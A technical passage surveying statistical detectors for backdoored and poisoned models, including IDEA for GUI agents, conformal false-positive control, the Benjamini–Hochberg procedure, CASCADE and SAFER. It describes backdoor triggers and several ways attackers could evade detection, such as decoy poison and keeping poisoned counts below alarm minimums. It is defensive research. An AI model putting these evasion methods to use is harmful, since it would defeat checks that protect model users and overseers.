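1. Measure how far the decision state is from the average clean state. If it is no further than about 95% of clean steps, the score is minus infinity and the check ends.
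2. Replace the instruction with up to four others, such as a request to click a different button, and take the median distance that the decision state moves. A small movement is suspicious.
3. Blur up to four regions of the screen, one at a time, and take the largest distance that the decision state moves. A large movement is suspicious.
4. Compare both movements with those of clean steps that are equally far from the average state.

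The last comparison matters because both movements tend to be larger on unusual clean screens. Kou and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of each movement on clean steps. They then define u as the number of standard deviations by which the effect of blurring exceeds its line, and v as the number by which the effect of changing the instruction falls short of its line. The score is

√(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²).

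In one attack, the trigger is an icon at a random place on the screen, and the agent clicks it. One step from this attack had u = 1.35 and v = 3.63, for a score of 3.87 against a threshold of 1.15. In another attack, a faint pattern covers the whole screen, and the attacker trains the agent to keep obeying changed instructions. A step from this attack had v = −1.73, so the instruction still had a lot of influence, but u = 5.00 was high enough to trigger an alarm. An earlier version of the score used the ratio of the two movements, so a strong response to the instruction could cancel a strong response to blurring. That version detected 51.3% of the steps with the faint pattern, while the final version detected 89.8%.

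The clean steps are split by app into three parts. The first defines the average state, the second sets the cut-off in step 1 and fits the two lines, and the third sets only the final threshold. The score therefore does not depend on the third part, as the conformal guarantee requires.

### IDEA's measured rates

Kou and colleagues repeated the division 20 times for each of five attacks. At a 1% target, IDEA flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of the clean test steps and at least 89.8% of the steps on which the agent carried out the attack. The best of 13 other detectors flagged 58.0% of such steps on its worst attack.

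The measured rate is below 1% largely because of rounding. The part that sets the final threshold has 246 to 359 steps, so the threshold is the second or third highest score and the expected rate is 0.67% to 1.00%. At a 0.5% target, the threshold is the highest score. The expected rate is then 0.28% to 0.40%, and the measured rates were 0.2% to 0.3%. The other detectors used the second and third parts together for calibration, so rounding lowered their permitted rate by slightly less.

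In the worst of the 20 divisions, IDEA flagged 7 of 298 clean steps, or 2.3%, more than twice the 1% target. Chance could explain the excess, since the Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.9% to 4.8% includes 1%. The result is even less surprising under the beta-binomial distribution, which also accounts for chance variation in the calibration set.

If the threshold was the second highest of 250 calibration scores, 7 or more alarms occur when at most one of the eight highest scores in the combined list belongs to a calibration step. Slightly more than half of the 548 scores in the list belong to test steps, which gives a probability of 5.8%. With 300 calibration steps and the third highest score as the threshold, the probability is 8.7%. It lies between 3% and 9% for all the calibration sizes that Kou and colleagues used, so about one division in 20 should produce such a result.

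The rates averaged over the 20 divisions show no sign of a fault, but the rate could still be 1% or higher on some attacks. Kou and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole apps, and the intervals for three of the five attacks extend above 1%.

They also chose the form of the score after seeing results for all five attacks, so they ran a blind test on two further agents. For the first agent, they collected new clean steps, using 800 to set the final threshold and 800 for testing. IDEA flagged 0.9% of the clean steps and 97.5% of the attacked ones. For the second agent, built on a different model, it flagged 0.8% of the clean steps and 88.3% of the attacked ones.

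A mistake in the first blind test showed that the guarantee can hold on inputs that are abnormal for the agent, as long as the calibration inputs are abnormal in the same way. Kou and colleagues forgot to resize the screenshots, so the agent completed only 60.1% of clean steps correctly and never responded to the trigger. IDEA still flagged only 8 of 800 clean test steps, because the calibration screenshots had the same fault.

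An earlier experiment, in which clean test steps came from the same recording sessions as some of the agent's training data, gave less reassuring false-positive rates of 1.6% to 2.0% across the five attacks. Kou and colleagues say that this division of the data does not support the guarantee, and they base no detection claims on it. All five rates come from a single division, so they are consistent with either a systematic mismatch or one unlucky calibration set.

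### How many clean steps IDEA needs

Kou and colleagues reduced the number of calibration steps for the two hardest attacks, reserving half of them for the final threshold. The expected rates assume no tied scores:

| Calibration steps | Steps for the final threshold | Expected false-positive rate | Moving icon: detection rate | Moving icon: false-positive rate | Faint pattern: detection rate | Faint pattern: false-positive rate |
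|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 3.8% | 81.2% | 2.7% | 77.3% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 50 | 2.0% | 86.9% | 1.2% | 78.2% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 100 | 1.0% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 71.5% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 200 | 1.0% | 95.2% | 0.8% | 88.3% | 0.9% |
| About 600 | 246 to 359 | 0.7% to 1.0% | 96.2% | 0.8% | 89.8% | 0.7% |

With 200 calibration steps, the false-positive rate is still on target, but IDEA detects only 71.5% of the steps with the faint pattern, while a simple distance from the average state detects 84.5%. Results also vary widely between divisions, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points for the faint pattern. At this size, the threshold is the highest of 100 scores, and only 100 steps determine the two fitted lines, so one unusual clean step can distort the threshold or the lines. Kou and colleagues conclude that IDEA needs about 400 calibration steps. That number excludes the steps that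 define the average state, and there are about as many of those as in the full calibration pool.

For the faint pattern, detection is higher with 100 steps than with 200. Kou and colleagues attribute this to the looser target and to chance. The cut-off in step 1 may also contribute. If none of the steps used to set the final threshold passes the cut-off, they all score minus infinity, and the threshold is minus infinity too. IDEA then flags every new step that passes the cut-off, including nearly all attacked ones. By the ranking argument, this should happen in about 25% of divisions with 100 calibration steps but only 3% with 200. The ties at minus infinity also reduce the expected false-positive rates for 50 and 100 steps to about 2.0% and 1.5%, which explains why the measured rates are below the expected rates in the table.

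Halving the target false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5% would require more calibration data. At 0.5%, the threshold depends on a single score even with the full pool, and detection falls to 70.2% for the moving icon and 56.9% for the faint pattern. Kou and colleagues therefore claim good detection only at 1%.

### Detectors that never raised an alarm

Two of the methods that Kou and colleagues compared with IDEA flagged no inputs, clean or attacked, because of tied scores. The first, SCALE-UP, multiplies the brightness of every pixel by 2, 3, 4 and 5 and measures how often the agent still takes the same action across these four copies, so its score can take only five values, from 0 to 1. The second rewords the instruction four times and compares the resulting actions in pairs, so its score can take at most seven values.

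For every agent, at least ten of the 1,000 calibration steps had the maximum score of 1, so the threshold for a 1% target was also 1.

Breaking the ties would not have made SCALE-UP an effective detector. In an earlier experiment with a slightly different version of the SCALE-UP score, Kou and colleagues added tiny random numbers to the calibration scores. SCALE-UP then flagged 0.6% to 1.2% of clean steps and at most 0.9% of attacked ones, no better than flagging steps at random.

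### Why calibration size affected the two detectors differently

For IDEA, fewer calibration steps mainly reduced detection, while the false-positive rate stayed close to what the theory predicts. For RPP, detection held up, but the false-positive rate was far from the predicted value. The comparison is not exact, because IDEA's target was 1% and RPP's was 5%. The 5% target is easier to meet with 100 examples, which makes RPP's deviations more striking.

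The difference lies mainly in how the teams chose their clean data. Kou and colleagues drew calibration and test steps from one collection, kept both out of the agent's training data, and randomly assigned apps to each. Lin and colleagues got false-positive rates near the target when they drew calibration and test images from one pool, but much higher rates in most other experiments.

Chance deviations from the target false-positive rate shrink as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 5% target, they are typically only 0.7 points. A rate that stays at 20% must have another cause, such as a different class mix in the calibration and clean test inputs, or different treatment of the two groups during training.

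A defender can notice an error of that size with fewer than 1,000 examples. A detector correctly calibrated on 100 images with RPP's rule would raise 20 or more alarms on 100 fresh clean images only about 0.1% of the time. A person has to confirm that the fresh images are clean, and they have to come from the data under inspection because images from the calibration pool would hide the mismatch.

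## What a controlled false-positive rate leaves open: false alarms in bulk and missed attacks

Suppose a deployed model receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are poisoned. A detector with a 95% detection rate and an actual false-positive rate of 1% raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 106 is real. At one minute per alarm, reviewing one day's alarms would take 168 hours.

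### How many alarms are real

If π is the share of inputs that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Catching all 100 poisoned inputs instead of 95 would barely help, since one alarm in 101 would then be real. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more, but it takes more clean examples. The table keeps the detection rate at 95%, although a stricter threshold would usually lower it:

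| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Smallest usable calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% (1 in 106) | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% (about 1 in 11.5) | 999 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% (about 1 in 2) | 9,999 |

The number of false alarms is also hard to predict with the smallest usable calibration set. Among defenders who calibrate on 999 clean examples for a 0.1% target, one in 20 gets more than about 2,990 false alarms a day and another one in 20 gets fewer than about 50.

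Poisoned inputs are often more common in a training set. If 5% of 50,000 images are poisoned, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate removes 2,375 poisoned images and 475 clean ones, so 83% of the images it removes are poisoned. The same threshold can therefore be nearly useless or quite satisfactory depending on the poisoned fraction π, which defenders don't know in advance.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

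A defender who cares about wasted reviews can control the false discovery rate instead. This is the share of alarms that are false, averaged over repeated use and counted as zero when there are no alarms. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To screen a batch of m inputs with a target false discovery rate q, the defender takes these steps:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each input.
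2. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
3. Compare the kth lowest p-value with the limit qk/m, for every k from 1 to m.
4. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit, and flag the k inputs with the lowest p-values. If no p-value meets its limit, flag nothing.

Suppose a defender has 99 clean examples, screens ten inputs and chooses q = 20%. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on up to 0.20. The sorted p-values are

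0.01, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.68, 0.83, 0.95.

The fourth p-value, 0.07, is below its limit of 0.08, and every later p-value is above its limit, so the detector flags the first four inputs. It flags the second input even though that input's p-value, 0.05, is above its own limit of 0.04.

The limits come from estimating the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. If the detector flags every input with a p-value at or below t, it flags at most about mt clean inputs. If it flags R inputs, the share of false alarms is therefore at most about mt/R, which is no more than q when t ≤ qR/m. The procedure uses the loosest limit that meets this condition, so it becomes stricter when few inputs look suspicious and looser when many do.

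An attacker can exploit this. In a batch of 10,000 with q = 10%, sending 900 easily recognised attacks raises the limit on p to about 1%, and the detector then also flags about 90 clean inputs. The false discovery rate is still within the 10% target, but reviewers have about 990 alarms to check.

Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values and a target of q, the average share of false alarms among flagged inputs is at most q times the share of clean inputs in the batch. If 20% of a training set is poisoned, a 10% target keeps the average share of false alarms to at most 8%. The defender can use the rest of the target by estimating the clean share from the number of high p-values and dividing q by that estimate, which is known as Storey's correction. For a deployed model with one poisoned input in 10,000, the correction makes almost no difference.

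### Why the p-values depend on one another

All the p-values in a batch use the same calibration set. If that set contains too few high scores, every clean input gets a p-value that is too low. Bates and colleagues show that, with n calibration examples and no tied scores, the p-values of any two clean inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). With 1,000 examples this is only about 0.001, but a large batch contains so many pairs that the effect can add up.

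The correlation between p-values invalidates Fisher's combination test, a standard way to check whether a batch contains anything unusual. The test sums −2 log p over the m inputs and raises an alarm if the total is too high for independent p-values. A correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration examples, multiplies the variance of the total by about 1 + m/n. With three test inputs per calibration example, the variance is four times its value under independence. For large samples, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% then raises a false alarm on 20.5% of clean batches.

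That figure is an average over calibration sets. For the worst tenth of them, the test raises a false alarm on at least 71.7% of clean batches. The problem is small when the batch is much smaller than the calibration set. By the same formula, a batch one tenth the size of the calibration set gives a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. For larger batches, Bates and colleagues give a correction that in effect divides the total's deviation from its expected value of 2m by √(1 + m/n).

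The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate because the dependence is positive, meaning that a low p-value for one clean input makes low p-values for the others more likely. For example, in a batch with no poisoned inputs, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of at least one alarm. Positive dependence bunches the false alarms into fewer batches, which does not raise that chance. The proof by Bates and colleagues also covers batches that contain poisoned inputs, as long as the clean inputs are independent of one another and of the calibration data.

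However, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets and batches. Song and colleagues warn that the share of false alarms in one batch can be far above the average, and that raising q after seeing too few alarms invalidates the guarantee. They address both problems with simulated bounds on the number of clean inputs flagged. Suppose that, with 90% confidence, at most 12 clean inputs have p-values below some limit. If the detector flags 60 inputs at that limit, then at most 20% of the alarms are false, with the same confidence. The bound still holds if the defender chooses the limit after seeing the results.

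### How many clean examples the procedure needs

The lowest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1). To flag R of m inputs, the procedure needs R p-values at or below qR/m, so 1/(n + 1) must be at most qR/m. This rearranges to

n + 1 ≥ m/(qR).

For a batch of 10,000 inputs, the smallest calibration sets are:

| Inputs flagged (R) | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199,999 | 99,999 | 49,999 |
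| 10 | 19,999 | 9,999 | 4,999 |
| 100 | 1,999 | 999 | 499 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 99 | 49 |

*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026), a paper on testing many observations at once, gives the same condition and notes that it is much harder to meet when outliers are rare. At these minimum sizes, all R flagged inputs must also score above every calibration example.

In the stream of 1,000,000 inputs, catching 95 poisoned inputs means flagging about 106 if 10% of the flagged inputs are false alarms. This requires at least 94,000 clean calibration examples. Dividing the day into smaller batches does not reduce this requirement, because the number of flagged inputs, R, shrinks along with the batch size, m.

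Deng and Fu express the condition as a minimum number of alarms. With 999 clean examples, a batch of 10,000 and q = 10%, the detector flags either at least 100 inputs or none. Suppose 50 inputs are poisoned and all of them score above every calibration example. About ten clean inputs will too. These 60 inputs each have a p-value of 0.1%, but the limit for 60 alarms is 0.06%, so the detector flags nothing. An ordinary threshold at the highest calibration score would have caught all 50 attacks, with about ten false alarms. An attacker who keeps the number of poisoned inputs in each batch below the minimum can therefore defeat the procedure even when the score separates poisoned from clean inputs almost perfectly.

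Randomised p-values help only a little. By Deng and Fu's formulas, the detector in this example would raise at least one alarm in 60% of such batches but flag only about three inputs on average. Giving the lowest random draws to the highest scores makes individual p-values invalid. In one simulation with a 5% target, it also raised the false discovery rate from 2.5% to 30.6%.

In general, other procedures also need clean data. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, compare the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on conformal p-values with the same procedure when the clean distribution is known exactly. If k outliers are easy enough to detect, the two perform similarly once n is around m/(qk). They also prove that when n is well below m, no procedure based on the same scores can both control the false discovery rate and match the ideal detection rate for every possible distribution.

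The calibration set can be smaller when outliers are common. If half of the inputs are detectable outliers, the number of clean examples required no longer grows with the batch size, and in some experiments five or ten were enough. The procedure is therefore better suited to a heavily poisoned training set than to a deployed model that is rarely attacked.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs the whole batch before it can flag anything. This works for a training set, but a detector that checks an agent's clicks has to decide before each click. Hennhöfer and colleagues point to online versions that test p-values as they arrive. Many of these are harder to justify with a shared calibration set, because sharing it makes the p-values dependent on one another.

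*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) removes the dependence between clean inputs' p-values by updating the calibration set as inputs arrive. Each clean input is then ranked against a growing set, which makes these p-values independent under exchangeability. As with recalibration on recent traffic, someone would have to confirm that each added input was clean.

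### A valid threshold on a useless score

Neither kind of control makes the suspicion score informative. A detector that ignores the input and uses a random number as its score still gets exactly the right false-positive rate from conformal calibration. At a 1% target, it flags about 10,000 of the 1,000,000 daily inputs, and on average one of the 100 poisoned ones. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 10%, it raises no alarm in at least 90% of batches, so a defender could wrongly conclude that there were no attacks. A score can also do worse than chance if poisoned inputs look more ordinary than clean ones.

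Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no detector can work against every possible backdoor. In their main theorem, a defender must decide whether a training set contains poison. The defender has the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly, but knows nothing about the attack. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some backdoor for which the detector does no better than guessing.

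The theorem requires that the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap, but a tiny overlap is enough. Let β be the largest overlap allowed, measured as one minus the total variation distance. If β = 0, the two distributions never produce the same input, and the theorem sets no limit on detection. For any positive β and a finite number of possible inputs, the training set must contain at least roughly

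√(β × number of possible inputs × log(1/(2e)))

examples for a detector to guarantee an error rate of e. With β = 0.001 and e = 10%, this is more than 10⁹⁴² for images the size of the MNIST handwritten digits and more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ for small colour photographs. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it is only about 60.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean images are drawn uniformly from all possible images, and the attacker draws poisoned images uniformly from a secret thousandth of them. The poisoned images look like clean draws until one repeats. As in the birthday problem, a repeat becomes likely only when the number of draws approaches the square root of the size of the secret set.

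This case is unrealistic because real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a model could not easily learn an arbitrary secret list as a trigger. The theorem also does not require the backdoor to work, so it covers many attacks that would be useless to an attacker. Pichler and colleagues' result rules out a guarantee of detection without assumptions, but it leaves useful detectors possible, and they acknowledge that detection can succeed in specific scenarios.

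The theorem also extends to single inputs. Suppose half of all cases involve a clean model with a clean input, and 1% involve a backdoored model with a poisoned input. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, every detector has a worst case in which its overall error is at least 1%, which is no better than a detector that passes everything.

Pichler and colleagues give a small example that is closer to what an attacker might do. The detector tests whether a data set's values along one fixed direction follow the clean distribution. An attacker who knows the direction reverses the labels of the poisoned points and shifts the points in a way that keeps the distribution of their values along that direction the same. With 75 of 150 points poisoned on average, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and raised no alarm, although the poison changed the trained classifier's decisions. A defender who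 wants a bound on missed attacks therefore has to assume something about the poison.

### Calibrating on suspected poison

CASCADE, Chen and colleagues' detector for image-caption pairs, relies on undiscovered poison resembling the poison it has already found. It first uses a captioning model to turn each picture into a representation of a suitable caption. It then compares the picture's match to this generated caption with its match to the actual one. A large difference suggests that someone replaced the caption.

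CASCADE fits three bell curves to these differences and clears any pair that has more than an 80% probability of belonging to the lowest curve. The 100 pairs with the largest differences become the reference set. Every other pair goes to a second stage, where its suspicion score is the average similarity of its caption to the reference captions. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference captions with an equal or lower score) / 101.

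The detector clears the pair if p ≤ ε. At ε = 5%, it clears a caption only if at most four reference captions have an equal or lower score. If poisoned pairs in the second stage are exchangeable with the reference pairs, the detector clears at most 5% of them on average.

The guarantee does not cover poisoned pairs that the first stage clears. If the first stage clears 2% of all poisoned pairs and the second clears 5% of the rest, 6.9% are missed in total. The miss rate also varies with the reference set, just as a false-positive rate varies with the calibration set. With 100 independent reference pairs and ε = 5%, the middle 90% of true miss rates in the second stage runs from 2.0% to 8.9%. Chen and colleagues say that at most 5% of poisoned pairs can pass "even in the worst case", which is too strong because the guarantee holds only on average.

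The proof also treats the scores as exchangeable, which is not quite right, because the detector compares each reference caption with the 99 others but a new caption with all 100. The effect should be small with this many captions, and including the new caption in every comparison would remove it.

Across eight attacks, 92% to 98% of the 100 pairs in the reference set were truly poisoned. Chen and colleagues do not list this figure for a ninth attack, LC, one of the two that CASCADE detected least well.

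Clean pairs in the reference set make the detector discard more clean data. Suppose eight of the 100 reference captions are clean, as in the least pure set, and they resemble other clean captions and score below all the poisoned ones. At ε = 5%, a clean pair in the second stage would pass only if its score ranked among the five lowest of nine, counting its own and the eight clean reference scores. The detector would therefore discard about 44% of such pairs. The measured false-positive rate for the attack with that reference set was 3.6%, but the threshold used for that measurement was chosen with knowledge of which pairs were poisoned.

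Most of the published results measure how well CASCADE ranks pairs, not whether a chosen ε gives the promised miss rate. The average AUROC was 0.987. Catching every poisoned pair required discarding 3.2% to 15.4% of clean pairs, depending on the attack, with an average of 5.79%. At that average, filtering a collection of 3.3 million pairs with 0.5% poisoned would discard about 190,000 clean pairs along with the 16,500 poisoned ones. Only 8% of the discarded pairs would be poisoned, but nobody has to review them, and plenty of data remains. Models trained on the filtered data averaged 58.2% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for training on clean data, and the attacks' average success rate fell from 80.4% to 0.12%.

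The attacker decides whether undiscovered poison resembles the reference set. Chen and colleagues built an attack whose trigger makes the image resemble the target and whose captions are written as separate natural descriptions instead of from a template. Catching every poisoned image-caption pair then required discarding 11.4% of the clean pairs, and the attack still succeeded 11.0% of the time after filtering.

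An attacker could also plant decoys. A hundred badly mismatched pairs captioned in one style could fill the reference set, while the real poison used another style. None of the three adaptive attacks that Chen and colleagues tested used decoys. The assumption is therefore credible for attackers who fill in templates, but not for those who know how the detector works.

### Limiting the poison among accepted inputs

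Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, propose a method for language models that needs no poisoned examples. It uses a clean calibration set and a batch of unlabelled inputs, and works as follows:

1. Compute suspicion scores for the calibration set and the batch.
2. Estimate the density of the scores in each, meaning how common each score is.
3. Estimate the clean share of the batch from the number of inputs that look very ordinary, as in Storey's correction.
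4. For each input, multiply the clean density at its score by the estimated clean share, and divide by the batch density. This estimates the probability that the input is clean.
5. Accept inputs in order of this probability, from highest to lowest, for as long as the estimated share of poison among accepted inputs stays at or below a target.

For example, suppose 80% of the batch is clean. If a score is equally common in the batch and the clean calibration set, an input with that score has an 80% probability of being clean. If the score is four times as common in the batch as in the calibration set, the probability is 20%.

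Hu and colleagues control a quantity they call the false acceptance rate. They describe it as the share of poisoned inputs that the detector accepts, but their formula defines it as the share of accepted inputs that are poisoned. These can be very different. For example, if a detector received 800 clean and 200 poisoned inputs and accepted all the clean ones and 88 of the poisoned ones, the poisoned share of accepted inputs would be 88/888 = 9.9%. That meets a 10% target, even though the detector accepted 44% of the poisoned inputs.

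When poison is rare, the target gives no protection. In the stream with 100 poisoned inputs among 1,000,000, only 0.01% of accepted inputs are poisoned even if the defender accepts everything. To let through at most five attacks, the defender would need a target of about 0.0005% and density estimates accurate enough to support it.

Hu and colleagues tested SAFER on three language models, three text collections, four attacks and two suspicion scores. They poisoned 20% of test inputs and set a 10% target for the share of accepted inputs that were poisoned. Averaged over ten runs, this share was above the target in 16 of the 72 combinations, but never higher than 11.7%. For most of the detectors they compared, it was near 20%, the same as accepting every input. When they poisoned 60% of test inputs, SAFER's rate reached 14% for one attack.

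One comparison used the same type of score in SAFER and in the detector by Xian and colleagues. On news articles with a rare-word trigger, the reported rates imply that their detector accepted practically every poisoned text, while SAFER accepted about 30%. SAFER may have done better because it responds to a surplus of inputs at any score, whereas an ordinary threshold responds only to high scores. But a surplus is visible only when many inputs in the batch carry the trigger.

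SAFER's guarantee is asymptotic, so it gives no definite bound on the false-positive rate for a calibration set of a particular size. Even under the theorem's most favourable smoothness assumption, the error term shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as much data. In tests on news articles, the false-positive rate with one score averaged 10.2% (standard deviation 5.8 percentage points) with 500 calibration examples and 500 test inputs, and 9.5% (standard deviation 3.1 points) with 2,000 calibration examples. The rate in a single batch can therefore be well above the target.

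The proof assumes that no poisoned input looks more ordinary than 90% of clean inputs. Without this assumption, step 3 would overestimate the clean share and the detector would accept too many inputs. When Hu and colleagues checked the assumption on their own attacks, at most 0.7% of poisoned inputs violated it in 71 of the 72 combinations, and 6.4% did in the other. The proof also requires clean inputs to be reasonably common at every score that occurs, which is not among its stated assumptions. That condition fails if poisoned inputs get scores that clean inputs never get, although the argument seems to require it only near one score.

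Hu and colleagues simulated overlapping scores that were normally distributed. The average rate was 7.4% with a gap of two standard deviations between clean and poisoned inputs, 11.6% with a gap of one, and 16.6% with a gap of half. The separation assumption is credible for the four attacks they tested, but none was designed to evade the score. Pichler and colleagues cite attacks designed to make poisoned inputs harder to separate from clean ones. A defender without poisoned examples could not tell whether the assumption still held.
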